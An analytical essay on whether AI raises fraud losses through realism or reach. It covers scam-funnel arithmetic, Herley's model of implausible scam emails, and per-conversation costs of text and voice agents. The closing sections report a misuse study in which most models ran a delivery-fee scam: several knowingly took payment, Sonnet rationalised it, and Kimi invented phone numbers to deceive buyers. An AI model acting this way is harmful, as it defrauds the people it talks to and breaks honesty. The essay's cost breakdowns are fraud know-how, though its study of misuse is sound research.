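# Realism and Reach in AI-Enabled Fraud: Which One Drives Losses?

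## How does a scam turn contacts into money?

A scam is a fraud that deceives someone into willingly sending money or handing over personal information. *ScamGPT*, a primer on AI and fraud by Swartz, Marwick and Larson, uses roughly this definition, which covers everything from a fake PayPal email to months of pretended romance. Total losses are uncertain because many victims never report, but an estimate for 2025 quoted in Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* gives a rough idea of their size.

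Scammers now use generative AI, which can write and translate text, clone a voice or fake a face on video. INTERPOL (2026) estimated that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, but people disagree about why.

One explanation is that AI makes scams more convincing, so a larger share of the people who see them fall for them. Press coverage usually takes this view. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Scams Drain Household Finances as Fraudsters Target Victims* (2026) is typical, blaming cloned voices, deepfakes and AI-written messages for making scams harder to doubt. The other explanation is that AI lets the same scammer reach more people and handle more of the replies. Schneier and Raghavan made this case early, in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023). Many computer science students were testing whether ChatGPT wrote better phishing emails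 than the usual spam, but Schneier and Raghavan thought this missed the real risk. They argued that scammers already had enough replies but lacked the labour to talk all those people into paying.

The answer affects what is worth defending, such as people's ability to spot a fake or the phone networks and platforms that carry the messages. It also affects what should be measured in misuse evaluations, which test how far a model will help with a crime.

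### The scam funnel

Most people who receive a scam message lose no money to it. They drop out at some point in a series of stages called the scam funnel. The scammer contacts people, some reply, the scammer talks with them, and some of them pay. The last stage is cash-out, in which the scammer has to move the payment somewhere he can spend it and the bank cannot recall it. The conversion rate for a stage is the share of people at that stage who go on to the next.

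Investigators and researchers have their own names for much the same sequence. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025), an account of a job scam probably run from Cambodia, divides it into the ping (cold contact), the zing (getting the target excited) and the sting (extracting money). *PreScam* (2026), a research benchmark built on scam conversations, divides it into initial contact, engagement and termination. Neither treats cash-out as a separate stage, but it deserves to be one because the scammer gains nothing from a payment that a bank recovers.

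How much work each stage takes depends heavily on the scam. Phishing emails involve hardly any conversation. *ScamGPT* describes a fictional but ordinary case in which Maria, 28, gets an email that looks like PayPal's, warning her that someone is trying to get into her account. She clicks the button to change her password, types her login into a copy of the PayPal site, and loses roughly $800. The scammer didn't have to talk to her, and could use the same page on the next thousand people at almost no extra cost.

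A romance-investment scam is nearly all conversation. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from Southeast Asian scam compounds, most of them trafficked workers. The scam often begins with a "wrong number" text. In the first few chats, the worker must find out the target's age, job, city and investment experience, and the team drops anyone who has little money, answers rarely or keeps doubting. Weeks or months of friendly messages follow. Senior staff then take over, steer the target to a fake trading platform, allow small withdrawals so that the platform looks legitimate, and push for larger deposits. Losses often run to tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on contact and conversation.

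The marketplace advance-fee scam is small and quick. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested AI models on a version in which a seller lists patio furniture for free, asks for a $70 delivery fee through a payment app and never delivers. The chat takes a few messages, but Squire points out that a working scam also needs a real listing, an account that the site's moderators don't remove and a way to move the money.

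A fake-executive payment request targets whoever in a company can send a wire. Brinsa (2026), in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, describes one from a US federal indictment. In October 2024, an employee at a New York investment bank received an email about a confidential deal, written as though the chief executive had sent it. It came with a nondisclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call. Prosecutors say the group sought about $2.85 million. Brinsa reports that the employee authorised a wire but the bank's back office stopped it, so the scam failed only at cash-out. Prosecutors allege that the group took about $129 million in all, from attempts on thousands of companies. No court has convicted the three men charged. If the allegation is right, even this fairly labour-intensive kind of fraud depended on a great many attempts.

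### Realism and reach

From here on, realism means how convincing AI output is to its target. It has four parts. Polish is fluent, error-free, professional-looking text or design, like the copied PayPal page. Personalisation is the use of details that fit the recipient. Impersonation fidelity is how closely a cloned voice, face or document matches the real one. Conversational skill is the ability to keep a target talking, build trust and answer doubts over many messages.

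A message can be well written and still implausible. The Cambodian job scam sent recruitment messages in six languages, using an AI model to smooth the wording, and offered more than $5 for a single "like" on TikTok. Online sellers charge under $10 for a thousand, and better wording did not make the offer more plausible. Plausibility also depends on the target, since the same fake can convince one listener and fail with another. In *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, host Patrick McKenzie notes that a scammer doesn't need a faithful clone to fool an employee who knows only that the chief executive is a man in his forties with a New England accent, because any voice that fits that description will do.

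Reach is the number of people who see a scam attempt. If a scammer sends a million emails and spam filters catch 900,000, the reach is at most 100,000.

Neither realism nor reach covers follow-up cost, which is what the scammer spends to pursue one person who has replied. Arguments for the "more people" side often count it as part of reach, but a scammer can reach many people and still be unable to afford to talk with those who reply. Schneier and Raghavan's point about labour is about this follow-up cost.

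Some AI capabilities increase both realism and reach, which is a large part of why the dispute is hard to settle by watching what scammers do. Translation is the clearest case. The Cambodian network used ChatGPT mostly to translate targets' messages into Chinese and its replies back into the targets' languages. This makes the messages more fluent for someone reading Kinyarwanda or Haitian Creole, and it lets a Chinese-speaking operator approach populations he could not have approached before. Automated personalisation also increases both. The essay *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* predicted that full automation would reduce the cost of a personalised attack to that of a mass email, so scammers would no longer have to choose between tailoring a message and sending it widely.

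Earlier papers tried to separate realism from reach. *Digital Deception* (Schmitt and Flechais, 2023) divides AI's contribution into realistic content, better targeting and personalisation, and automated infrastructure for running many attacks at once. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) lists engaging a target and scaling up as separate stages of a crime.

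Evidence from scammers supports both explanations. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), every scam operation the company had banned that year used AI primarily as a "scaling and efficiency tool". That supports the case for reach, but OpenAI sees only what scammers type into its own products, and much of the "efficiency" was translation, which also makes the text read better. An AI specialist at one syndicate told Gressel and colleagues, "It saves us time and makes our scripts more convincing."

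### The arithmetic of losses

The funnel can be written as a sum:

losses = people reached × share who reply × share of repliers who pay × average payment − money blocked or recovered

This equation is true by definition, so any disagreement is about what changes its terms. "Average payment" means the average total each victim sends, so a person who makes six deposits on a fake trading platform counts as one victim, with the six deposits added together.

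In a hypothetical scam, 1,000,000 messages reach people and 1% get a reply, which starts 10,000 conversations. Of the people who reply, 2% pay $2,000 each, so 200 victims lose a total of $400,000. If sending messages is free, each conversation costs the scammer $20, and nobody blocks or recovers any payments, the scammer spends $200,000 on conversations and makes a profit of $200,000.

Now change one thing at a time.

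| Change to the invented example | Conversations | Payers | Victims lose | Follow-up cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 200 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Twice as many people reached | 20,000 | 400 | $800,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Twice the share who reply | 20,000 | 400 | $800,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Twice the share of repliers who pay | 10,000 | 400 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
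| Twice the average payment | 10,000 | 200 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Half the cost per conversation | 10,000 | 200 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

Because losses are a product of factors, doubling any one factor doubles the losses. Victims lose $800,000 whether the scammer reaches twice as many people or persuades twice the share of those who reply. This still holds when banks block some payments, provided they stop the same proportion as before. The difference matters to the scammer because he pays for every conversation. If each one costs $20, he keeps much more by doubling the share who pay than by doubling reach. At $1 each, he would keep $780,000 after doubling reach and $790,000 after doubling the share who pay, a difference he would barely notice.

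Follow-up cost is not in the loss identity, so halving it does not directly change victims' losses. It affects them by determining which scams are worth running. A conversation pays for itself when it costs less than the share of repliers who pay times the average payment. In the example, that is 2% of $2,000, or $40, which is twice the $20 cost of a conversation. With Squire's $70 delivery fee and the same 2% share, an average conversation brings in $1.40, too little to justify spending $20. According to Squire, a scammer who uses a model can solve this if the conversations are very cheap, go mostly to people who will pay, or bring in enough from the payers to cover the cost of everyone else.

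### What "bottleneck" can mean

If every factor counts equally in the product, it makes little sense to call one the bottleneck just because it is small. In the example, the 1% reply rate limits the scam's income no more than the 2% payment rate does.

"Drives" can still mean the factor that is easiest to raise. If another million messages cost $500 and a better closing script takes six months of training, the scammer buys messages. McKenzie gives the old example of computer viruses that lock a machine and demand $500. Spreading the virus cost almost nothing, so one payer in a thousand was enough and the scammers had no reason to improve that rate.

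It can also mean a factor that caps the rest. Suppose the gang in the example has staff for only 5,000 conversations. Half the replies go unanswered, and victims lose $200,000. Sending another million messages or doubling the replies with a better subject line would add nothing. The gang can make more only by handling more conversations or getting more out of each one. Schneier and Raghavan described this situation. Cash-out can be a cap as well. If the gang's accounts can take in only $300,000 before the banks shut them, the gang can't collect more than that, however good its emails are.

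The doubling rule fails when one stage of a scam has a cap, and which stage limits the scam can change. Once software takes over the conversations, the limit may instead be cashing out or getting past the spam filter. Evidence that something limited scams in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that it limits them now.

### Why the factors do not stay put

The table also simplifies by changing one factor while holding the others fixed, whereas the stages of a real scam interact. A more convincing message changes who replies as well as how many people do. It may attract people who would have ignored a cruder message and who will back out when asked for money. That possibility underlies the argument that some scammers do better with an implausible opening.

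In the same example, suppose a better message doubles the replies to 20,000, but none of the new repliers pay. There are still 200 payers, and victims still lose $400,000. But follow-up now costs $400,000, so the scammer no longer makes a profit.

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) simulated a scammer whose contacts included scambaiters, which are AI agents that pose as victims to waste a scammer's time. The scammer paid for every turn of conversation, with scambaiters and real victims alike. Average earnings fell steadily as scambaiters made up more of the contacts, and became a loss at some point above 55%. Over most of that range, the scammer still got money from about half of the real victims, so earnings fell even though the scammer was no less persuasive. The 55% figure depends on the costs and payments built into the simulation, so it should not be applied to real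 fraud.

A better message may also attract many more people who pay. Schneier and Raghavan expected a subtle and flexible AI scammer to find a much larger pool of victims than the people who believe in a Nigerian king's fortune. With the invented numbers, pursuing 10,000 extra repliers costs $200,000, so the better message raises profit only if more than 100 of them send the $2,000.

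## Why would a scammer send an unconvincing message?

In the "Nigerian" email, a stranger claiming to be an official or a lawyer asks for help moving a fortune out of his country. He offers a generous share, but anyone who agrees soon learns that there are fees to pay first. Police and researchers call this advance-fee fraud, or a 419 scam, after the article of the Nigerian criminal code on fraud. The story is so well known that most recipients find it funny. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley asked why the senders don't name another country. He concluded that the scammer may earn more because most recipients dismiss the email.

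### The model

Herley starts with a population of N people, of whom M are viable targets, meaning people who would pay if the scammer pursued them. The victim density, d, is M/N. If 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 would pay, d is 1/100. The scammer also has to be able to get the money out and keep it, so being rich or trusting is not enough to make someone viable.

Pursuing a person costs the scammer C. If the person never pays, they are a false positive and the scammer loses C. If the person pays, the scammer gains G, which is the payment minus C. For example, if the payment is $200 and the effort costs $20, C is $20 and G is $180.

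The scammer can't see who is viable, so he makes mistakes in both directions. The true positive rate, tp, is the share of viable targets he pursues. The false positive rate, fp, is the share of everyone else he pursues. His expected return is

E = (d·tp·G − (1−d)·fp·C)·N

The first term is what he earns from viable targets, and the second is what he wastes on the others.

The simplest strategy is to pursue everyone, which makes tp and fp both equal to 1. That is profitable only if

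d > C/(G+C)

Since G + C is the victim's payment, this is the same break-even rule as before. When 1% of people are viable, G must be more than 99 times C. A scammer who can't meet that condition has to choose whom to pursue.

### Choosing whom to pursue

Suppose a scammer scores everyone on whatever he can observe, such as where they live, what they do, or whether they have fallen for a scam before, and pursues everyone above a cutoff. If the cutoff is very high, he pursues a few people who are almost certain to pay and misses most of the others who would have paid. As he lowers the cutoff, he reaches more people who would pay, but also more false positives, who would not.

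A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve graphs this trade-off, with fp on the horizontal axis and tp on the vertical axis. Each point on the curve is one possible cutoff. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the scammer pursues nobody, to the top right, where he pursues everybody. If his scores are worthless, it is a straight diagonal, because lowering the cutoff always adds the same share of both groups. If they are useful, it rises steeply at first, while he is adding mostly good prospects, and then flattens. The area under the curve measures how good the scores are. In Herley's main example the area is 0.9, which means that a randomly chosen viable target has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-viable one 90% of the time.

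To find the best cutoff, imagine lowering it slightly. The true positive rate rises by a small amount Δtp, which brings in d·Δtp·G·N. The false positive rate rises by Δfp, which costs (1−d)·Δfp·C·N. The scammer should keep going until the extra cost catches up with the extra income, which happens where the slope of the curve, Δtp/Δfp, equals

((1−d)/d) × (C/G)

When this number is high, the scammer should stop early, on the steep part of the curve near the bottom left. So he should be choosier about whom he pursues when conversations are expensive, each victim pays little, or viable targets are rare.

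### Why rare victims make scammers cautious

Herley works through a case where G is nine times C. The table applies his rates to 100,000 people, and the last row uses the $180 and $20 from above.

| | 1 in 10 people viable | 1 in 100 people viable |
|---|---|---|
| Best slope | 1 | 11 |
| Share of viable targets pursued | 81.8% | 34.0% |
| Share of other people pursued | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| People pursued | about 24,600 | about 1,630 |
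| Victims | 8,180 | 340 |
| Profit | about $1.14 million | about $35,000 |

When the density of viable targets falls tenfold, the number of victims falls about 24-fold, because the scammer can no longer afford to pursue most of the viable targets who remain. With his old cutoff, he would have found 818 victims instead of 340, but he would also have paid for about 18,000 useless conversations and lost about $213,000.

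The effect is much larger at very low densities. In a population of 200 million where 1 person in 100,000 is viable, 2,000 people would pay. If G is 100 times C and the scores are as good as those in the table, the most profitable plan is to pursue about four of them (0.19%). That rises to about 70 people if the scores rank pairs correctly 95% of the time, and to about 640 at 99%. But a scammer needs many past victims to learn what a good prospect looks like, and he won't have them when victims are this rare. Herley also suggested feeding scammers fake victims, as in the scambaiting simulation described earlier, because each fake lowers the density the scammer faces.

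The formula allows a scammer to be less choosy when the payoff is huge, but only if he can survive a long losing streak. Suppose G is 1,000 times C and 1 person in 10,000 is viable. The best slope is then about 10, and the least promising people still worth pursuing pay roughly one time in a thousand. At $20 per attempt, a scammer with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts. Herley puts the chance that he runs out of money before finding anyone at about 60%. That is too high, because it treats everyone he pursues as if they were among the least promising, but the risk is real. During a losing streak, he also can't tell whether he is unlucky or his plan is bad.

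If the scammer needs a victim every 20 attempts to stay in business, he has to operate where the curve's slope is about 500 instead of 10. The share of viable targets he pursues then drops from about a third to under 1%. A small operator therefore has more reason to be selective than a rich one running the same scam.

### Letting the targets sort themselves

A scammer sending mass email knows almost nothing about the recipients, so he has little to base a score on. Herley's idea is that he can use the email itself to sort them. Sending it costs next to nothing, so nearly all his expense is the follow-up cost. In the model's terms, he "pursues" whoever replies, and he can influence who replies mainly through the wording of the first message.

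An unconvincing message leads sceptical people to select themselves out without any effort by the scammer. People who have seen the scam story before delete the message. Others look it up or ask a relative or their bank. In May 2011, Google was already suggesting "Nigerian Scam" to anyone who typed "Nigeria". The few people who still reply are more likely than average to pay.

A more believable story would get more replies. Herley accepts that some of the extra replies would come from people who would pay, but still expects the story to earn less. In the earlier invented scam, with a million messages, $20 conversations and $2,000 payments, an implausible email might get 10,000 replies and 200 payers. It would take in $400,000 and make a profit of $200,000 after the cost of the conversations. A plausible email might get 50,000 replies and 400 payers. It would take in twice as much, $800,000,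 but the conversations would cost $1 million, for a loss of $200,000.

Herley offers little data for the claim that real scammers think this way. On a website that catalogues scam emails, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country. The emails in his own inbox were similar. He otherwise argues by elimination. He doubts that the scammers are stupid, because the scam takes inventiveness and skill at manipulation, usually in a second language. Someone who can invent a corrupt official and a secret deposit box could also choose a different country for the story. A victim who is ready to send a large sum would presumably send it to an address outside Nigeria.

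He also assumes that sending the first email takes almost no effort, which is only roughly true. Isacenkova, Thonard and colleagues describe 419 emails in *Inside the SCAM Jungle* as low-volume and sent by hand from webmail accounts, unlike ordinary spam. If a person has to find each address and send each message, an implausible story that nearly everyone ignores wastes some of that work, which reduces its advantage.

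Popular accounts have stretched Herley's argument to cover bad spelling. According to Business Insider's *There's A Reason Nigerian Scammers Are So Obvious In Their Emails*, which draws on *Think Like a Freak*, typos are a key part of the scam. Reid (2019), in *The clever reason scammers can't spell*, told readers at the University of St Andrews that scammers know an occasional mistake works, and credited Herley with exploring the topic. Herley's paper doesn't mention spelling mistakes. A famous scam story puts off people who know the scam, but a typo puts off careful readers, who aren't obviously the ones who would back out later. Reid was also writing about phishing. When the victim types a password into a fake page, the scammer doesn't spend time talking to them, so a mistake that drives people away saves him no time and gets him fewer passwords.

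### Do scammers do this on purpose?

The catalogue of emails shows what scammers send, but not what makes money. The anthropologist Radu Umbres made this objection in Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*. Perhaps beginners send most of the "Nigerian" emails and hardly ever succeed, while a few better scammers earn far more with other stories. In that case the familiar format would be "the weapon of the weak scammer", and we could learn nothing from it about the best strategy.

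Umbres also had more ordinary explanations for the choice of country. Some victims travel to check that the deal is real, and he had heard of one who met a fake minister in actual government offices, which is hard to arrange if the scammer doesn't live in that country. Nigeria suits the story because people abroad associate it with oil money and corruption. Scammers also learn from successful friends and relatives, so a format that worked once would spread through the region. That would explain the other West African countries in the catalogue even if no scammer had thought about false positives.

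A scammer's opening message may be unconvincing because the gang's most junior members send it. In Schneier on Security's *Interview with a Nigerian Internet Scammer*, a man calling himself John, who said he was a former 419 scammer just out of prison, describes gangs in which young "foot soldiers" collect addresses and send the first emails. They pass anyone who replies to a colleague with better English. His account gives this explanation some support, though nobody has verified his identity. The gang may still benefit if crude messages screen out skeptical recipients, but it didn't need to plan that.

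Unskilled scammers may even hurt more skilled ones. In *The Economics of Scams*, Miles and Pyne (2017) model a market in which failed attempts by low-ability scammers put people on their guard before a more able scammer reaches them. If so, crude emails reduce the number of viable targets for all scammers.

Umbres proposed checking where the scammers are. If many of them falsely claim to be in Nigeria, they are choosing the story despite having no local reason to use it. The available figures slightly support Herley. 419eater's *Letters Section Introduction*, written by people who bait scammers as a hobby, estimates that 50% to 55% of 419 attempts come from Western and Southern Africa. In Herley's catalogue, 85% of emails placed the money in West Africa. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that many senders elsewhere used a West African story. But they come from different collections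 of emails, and as Umbres pointed out, some senders in London or Madrid may well be Nigerians using contacts at home.

Nigerian scammers can hide where they are. In *Scambaiter*, Park, Jones and colleagues (2014) advertised overpriced goods on Craigslist and collected 13,215 opening messages from scammers posing as buyers. About half of the internet addresses they recorded were in Nigeria, yet 91% of the phone numbers were registered in the United States. One "buyer" wanted a phone sent to a son in California. So the senders of the classic email could probably have disguised themselves too, at least at first. Herley's account would explain why the Craigslist scammers hid their location and the email senders didn't. A person selling a phone is already waiting for a stranger to write, and the scam is over in a few partly automated messages, so the scammers had little reason to put anyone off.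 The difference could also arise if different people with different skills were running the two scams.

The Craigslist study also contains an example of self-selection. Park and colleagues priced their goods slightly above the cost of a new item to keep real buyers away, and no real buyer ever paid. This suggests that an unattractive offer can sort people very well, although the researchers knew exactly whom they wanted to repel.

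### Testing the steps of the argument

Researchers have tested some steps of Herley's explanation, including the claim that the old story repels most people. Jakobsson and Yen (2015), in *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams?*, showed 107 people eight emails and asked them to pick the main risk in each. People did best on the two traditional Nigerian emails, with up to 93% choosing correctly. They did much worse on four targeted emails, such as replies to Craigslist ads, where 42% to 63% gave answers suggesting they had missed the danger. Nobody had money at stake in this quiz. The results support the claim that an implausible story drives people away, but they can't show whether those who remain are the ones who pay.

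The model also assumes that replying reveals something about a person. George, Teunisse and Case (2020), in *Gotcha! Behavioural validation of the Gullibility Scale*, gave 219 psychology students a questionnaire and sent them fake phishing emails six weeks later. Those who clicked had scored higher for gullibility. Again, the study did not measure what happened after the click. "Gullible" may also be the wrong word for people who fall for the Nigerian email. According to the linguist quoted in flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, the victims were mainly well-educated Westerners such as professors, doctors and bankers. This would still fit the model, which requires only that people who reply are more likely to pay, whatever the reason.

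The argument that implausible messages filter for likely victims depends mostly on whether people who answer them pay more often than people who answer plausible ones. The closest thing to a check is *It's All Over but the Crying* (Modic and Anderson, 2015), which analysed 6,609 responses to an online survey. Only 1% of participants found the advance-fee email plausible, the lowest figure for any of ten scams. If implausibility filters well, the people who responded to that email should have been unusually likely to lose something. In the survey, 146 people had responded to it and 57 had lost something, a ratio of 39%, compared with 38% across all ten scams.

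That result counts against Herley's argument, but only weakly. The participants were volunteers who had followed a link from a BBC article, and the researchers counted lost time or hope as a loss along with lost money. More importantly, the survey compares different scams. The figure was 22% for phishing and 80% for auction fraud, a difference that probably has more to do with how each scam works than with how believable it is. A proper test would compare two versions of the same scam.

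John's figures suggest that even when a scam story is famous, most of the people who reply are false positives, who never pay. According to Finextra's *Interesting interview with 419er*, about 1% of the people he contacted replied, and perhaps 1 in 20 of those sent money. That would mean about 1 in 2,000 people contacted paid, far more than Herley's guess of 1 in 10,000 or fewer. But John said he took addresses by hand from particular online forums, so he had done some of the sorting before he sent anything.

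The effect of spelling mistakes has been tested even less. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) put errors and other clues into fake phishing emails, and many people clicked anyway. The researchers guessed that the clues weren't decisive for many users, but said they didn't know what effect the clues had. In any case, a high click rate can't show whether errors draw responses from better targets.

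No published study appears to have directly tested deliberate implausibility or misspelling. Someone would have to send randomly chosen people a plausible or an implausible version of the same scam, then record how many replied, how long each conversation took and how many paid. Researchers can't take people's money, and any scammers who have run such a test don't publish the results. Jakobsson and Yen reason that the practice must still work for some scams, or scammers would have dropped it. But an unprofitable method can survive for years if new scammers take it up as fast as others abandon it. Herley has shown that an unconvincing message can be more profitable than a convincing one, but we can only guess whether it usually is, or whether scammers choose it for that reason.

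### When sorting stops paying

Another paper by Herley, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues more generally that to make money from a large population, criminals need either costs that scale or a cheap way to find viable targets. Costs scale when doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the total cost, as with spam, but not when each target takes separate work, as with a phishing email researched and written for one recipient.

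The Nigerian scam begins as a mass mailing and turns into one-to-one manipulation when somebody answers. This second stage is worth the effort only if the people who answer are good prospects, which is hard to achieve. In Herley's example, 1 person in 10,000 is viable and the scammer needs 1 success in every 20 attempts. He therefore needs a feature or message that picks out viable targets at 500 times the rate of everyone else. By comparison, mammograms flag women who have cancer at about 14.5 times the rate of women who don't, after decades of work and with millions of cases to learn from.

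This argument depends on C being well above zero. As C falls towards zero, so does the density needed to make pursuing everyone profitable, and the best point on the ROC curve moves to the top right. Herley argues that spammers have little reason to hold back if false positives cost nothing and missed victims mean lost income. An implausible story then has no advantage, because it only turns away people who might have paid.

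Of the two invented emails, the plausible one still gets 50,000 replies and 400 payers, and the implausible one still gets 10,000 replies and 200 payers.

| Cost per conversation | Profit from the implausible email | Profit from the plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $200,000 | −$200,000 |
| $10 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| $1 | $390,000 | $750,000 |

If each conversation costs less than $10, the scammer should switch to the believable story. The $10 figure depends entirely on the invented reply and payment rates, but some threshold exists whenever the believable story brings in more people who pay.

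A shortage of staff can make the implausible email more profitable even when each conversation is cheap. If the gang can handle only 5,000 conversations, it finds 100 payers among people who answered the implausible email and 40 among those who answered the plausible one. Scam compounds deal with the same shortage by screening people during the first few chats. Software that can hold the conversation lowers the cost of each one and eases the staff shortage, and both changes weaken the case for sending an unconvincing message.

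## What changes when a machine can hold the conversation?

Schneier and Raghavan based their 2023 essay on Herley's idea that the Nigerian email saves scammers from talking to doubters. They expected that once software could do the talking cheaply, one scammer with a laptop would run hundreds or thousands of cons at once, at any hour and in any language. Developers had already run LLaMA, a leaked Facebook model, on powerful laptops, so the scammer wouldn't need access to a company's servers.

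They also thought that a well-known weakness of language models would help con artists. The models of the time often made things up with complete confidence, and a con artist constantly has to invent details to answer unexpected questions.

Manish Goregaokar, the guest on the Complex Systems episode, applied this to people who have never felt at risk, many of whom assume they are too smart to fall for the Nigerian scam. If Herley is right, they have also been safe because they weren't worth a scammer's time, and they lose that protection when a machine can hold the conversation for the scammer.

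All this requires software that is both cheap and persuasive. There is much better evidence that it is cheap than that it persuades people.

### The same scam with cheaper conversations

In the invented scam, a million messages drew 10,000 replies, and 200 of the people who replied paid $2,000 each. Suppose a more convincing message brought in 20,000 extra replies. If these new repliers were warier and only 0.5% of them paid, compared with 2% of the original group, the scam would gain 100 payers.

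| | Original message | More convincing message |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Payers | 200 | 300 |
| Victims lose | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Profit at $20 per conversation | $200,000 | $0 |
| Profit at $10 per conversation | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Profit at $0.10 per conversation | $399,000 | $597,000 |

An extra reply is worth $10 on average (0.5% of $2,000). If a conversation costs $20, the scammer loses $10 on each one, and the better message eliminates his profit. If it costs $0.10, he keeps nearly all of the extra $200,000.

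The 0.5% is a guess, but at $0.10 per conversation, the scammer loses little if it is wrong. If none of the new repliers pay, he loses $2,000, compared with $400,000 if each conversation cost $20. To break even on the new repliers, he needs 1 in 20,000 of them to pay at $0.10 per conversation, compared with 1 in 100 at $20.

Cheaper conversations also make smaller payments profitable for scammers. If 2% of people who reply end up paying and each conversation costs $20, the average payment has to exceed $1,000 to turn a profit. If each conversation costs $0.10, the average payment only has to exceed $5.

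If the scammer keeps sending the original message, his victims lose $400,000 no matter how little the conversations cost him. Losses rise when he uses the savings to do something that wasn't worth doing before, such as sending the better message or running a scam with smaller payments.

The gang's takings also rise if it had been short of staff. With staff for only 5,000 conversations, it would have taken $200,000 with the original message and $100,000 with the more realistic one. Once software answers everyone, it takes $400,000 with the original message and $600,000 with the more realistic one. Half of the increase from $200,000 to $600,000 comes from handling more people and half from greater realism, but the realism raises takings only once the staff shortage is gone.

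### What a conversation costs now

Squire measured the cost of text conversations in November 2026, using the free-furniture scam. Ten current models each played both the seller and the buyer in 120 chats. The 1,200 chats cost $18.12 in total, or about 1.5 cents each. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of them, so the cost per payment was about 2.5 cents.

A real scammer would pay only for the seller's half of each chat. Counting only that half, four of the models (DeepSeek, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM) cost less than half a cent per payment. Anthropic's Opus cost about 13 cents, because its chats cost more and fewer of them ended in payment.

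Real buyers would surely pay less often than simulated ones, but this hardly affects the conclusion about cost. At 1.5 cents per chat, a single $70 delivery fee would cover the $60 cost of 4,000 chats. Real chats may also run longer, since half of the paying buyers in the simulation had paid by their third turn. Even if each chat cost ten times as much, the scammer would cover the cost if about 1 buyer in 400 paid.

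A romance scam involves far more talking. Squire's figures imply very roughly half a cent per exchange of messages, so 50 exchanges a day for two months would cost about $15. The real cost could be several times higher, because a model has to process some of the earlier conversation again before each reply. That would still be tiny next to losses of tens of thousands of dollars.

Running scams by voice is more expensive. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), researchers built phone agents that tried to carry out common scams from start to finish, without real victims. The agents succeeded 36% of the time, and each success cost less than $0.75 on average. Many failures came from mishearing, such as taking down a password incorrectly.

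Voice agents have become more reliable since then. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes a test in which people held live conversations with voice models to complete tasks such as ordering a takeaway.

| Voice model | Cost per hour of input audio | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview (Minimal) | $1.50 | 74.6% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 (High) | $4.80 | 94.7% |
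| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (High) | $10.75 | 91.5% |

People most liked talking to the cheapest of these agents, but it sometimes sounded as though it had done the task when it hadn't. A scammer who wants a bank login needs an agent that is both pleasant and accurate, and pleasant agents aren't always accurate.

Prices have not fallen steadily either. xAI's *Grok Voice Agent API* (2025) lists a launch price of $0.05 a minute, or $3 an hour, for the company's first voice agent for developers. The second generation costs $4.80 an hour plus a small fee per message, according to Vercel's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0*. At that price, a ten-minute call costs about $0.80. In the invented scam, it is worth spending up to $10 to pursue each extra replier, enough for about two hours on the phone.

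These prices exclude the phone lines, accounts and fake profiles that a scammer also needs. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the identity documents for a fake profile often cost $70 to $100, so the profile may now cost more than the conversations held through it.

### Will the models do the work?

Cheap models are no use to a scammer if they refuse to run the scam. Squire gave each model a plain description of the job, with no trick to bypass its safety training. The instructions never used the word "scam", but they told the model to discourage pickup and get the buyer to send money for delivery.

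Eight of the ten models went along with the scam in almost every chat. Grok refused in all 120 of its chats. Meta's Muse stopped and warned the buyer in 55 of its 120. Opus usually agreed but then let the buyer pay on delivery, which defeats the scam.

In 133 chats, the model acting as the seller recognised a possible scam, in its private reasoning or in a message, and still took the money. Anthropic's Sonnet accounted for 65 of these. In one of those chats, it reasoned that the sale was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture.

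A scammer needs only one model that complies. Squire judged that five of the ten models showed no meaningful protective behaviour, including some of the cheapest, so refusals by the others would inconvenience a scammer but not stop him.

The success rates need more careful interpretation because Squire wrote four types of buyer who all wanted the furniture and were willing to pay for delivery. The types differed in what it took to reassure them.

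| Buyer | What reassured them | Share who paid when the seller played along |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Knowing where to send the money | 89% |
| Progressive | A delivery date and steady terms | 87% |
| Cautious | A firm delivery time, a phone number or a split payment | 92% |
| Guarded | Evidence of a real, findable person | 21% |

The cautious buyers usually gave in when the seller offered to take $35 now and $35 on delivery. That offer didn't work on the guarded buyers, who wanted a name or a phone number. Kimi, a Chinese model, invented a phone number in 16 chats with guarded buyers and got paid in all 16.

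This is good evidence that Kimi will lie to get the money. It is very little help in judging whether the lie would fool anyone, because the guarded buyer's instructions listed a phone number among the things that would persuade it. A suspicious person could also have called the number, but the buyer had no way to do so.

In one chat, the buyer behaved as no person would. Muse, playing the seller, warned the buyer not to send money before receiving the furniture. Muse, playing the buyer, treated the warning as a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model, and ignored it. The seller then resumed its pitch, and the buyer paid. Squire doesn't present the payment rates as estimates for real people, and they shouldn't be used that way. The experiment measures whether models will run the scam and how much it costs to run.

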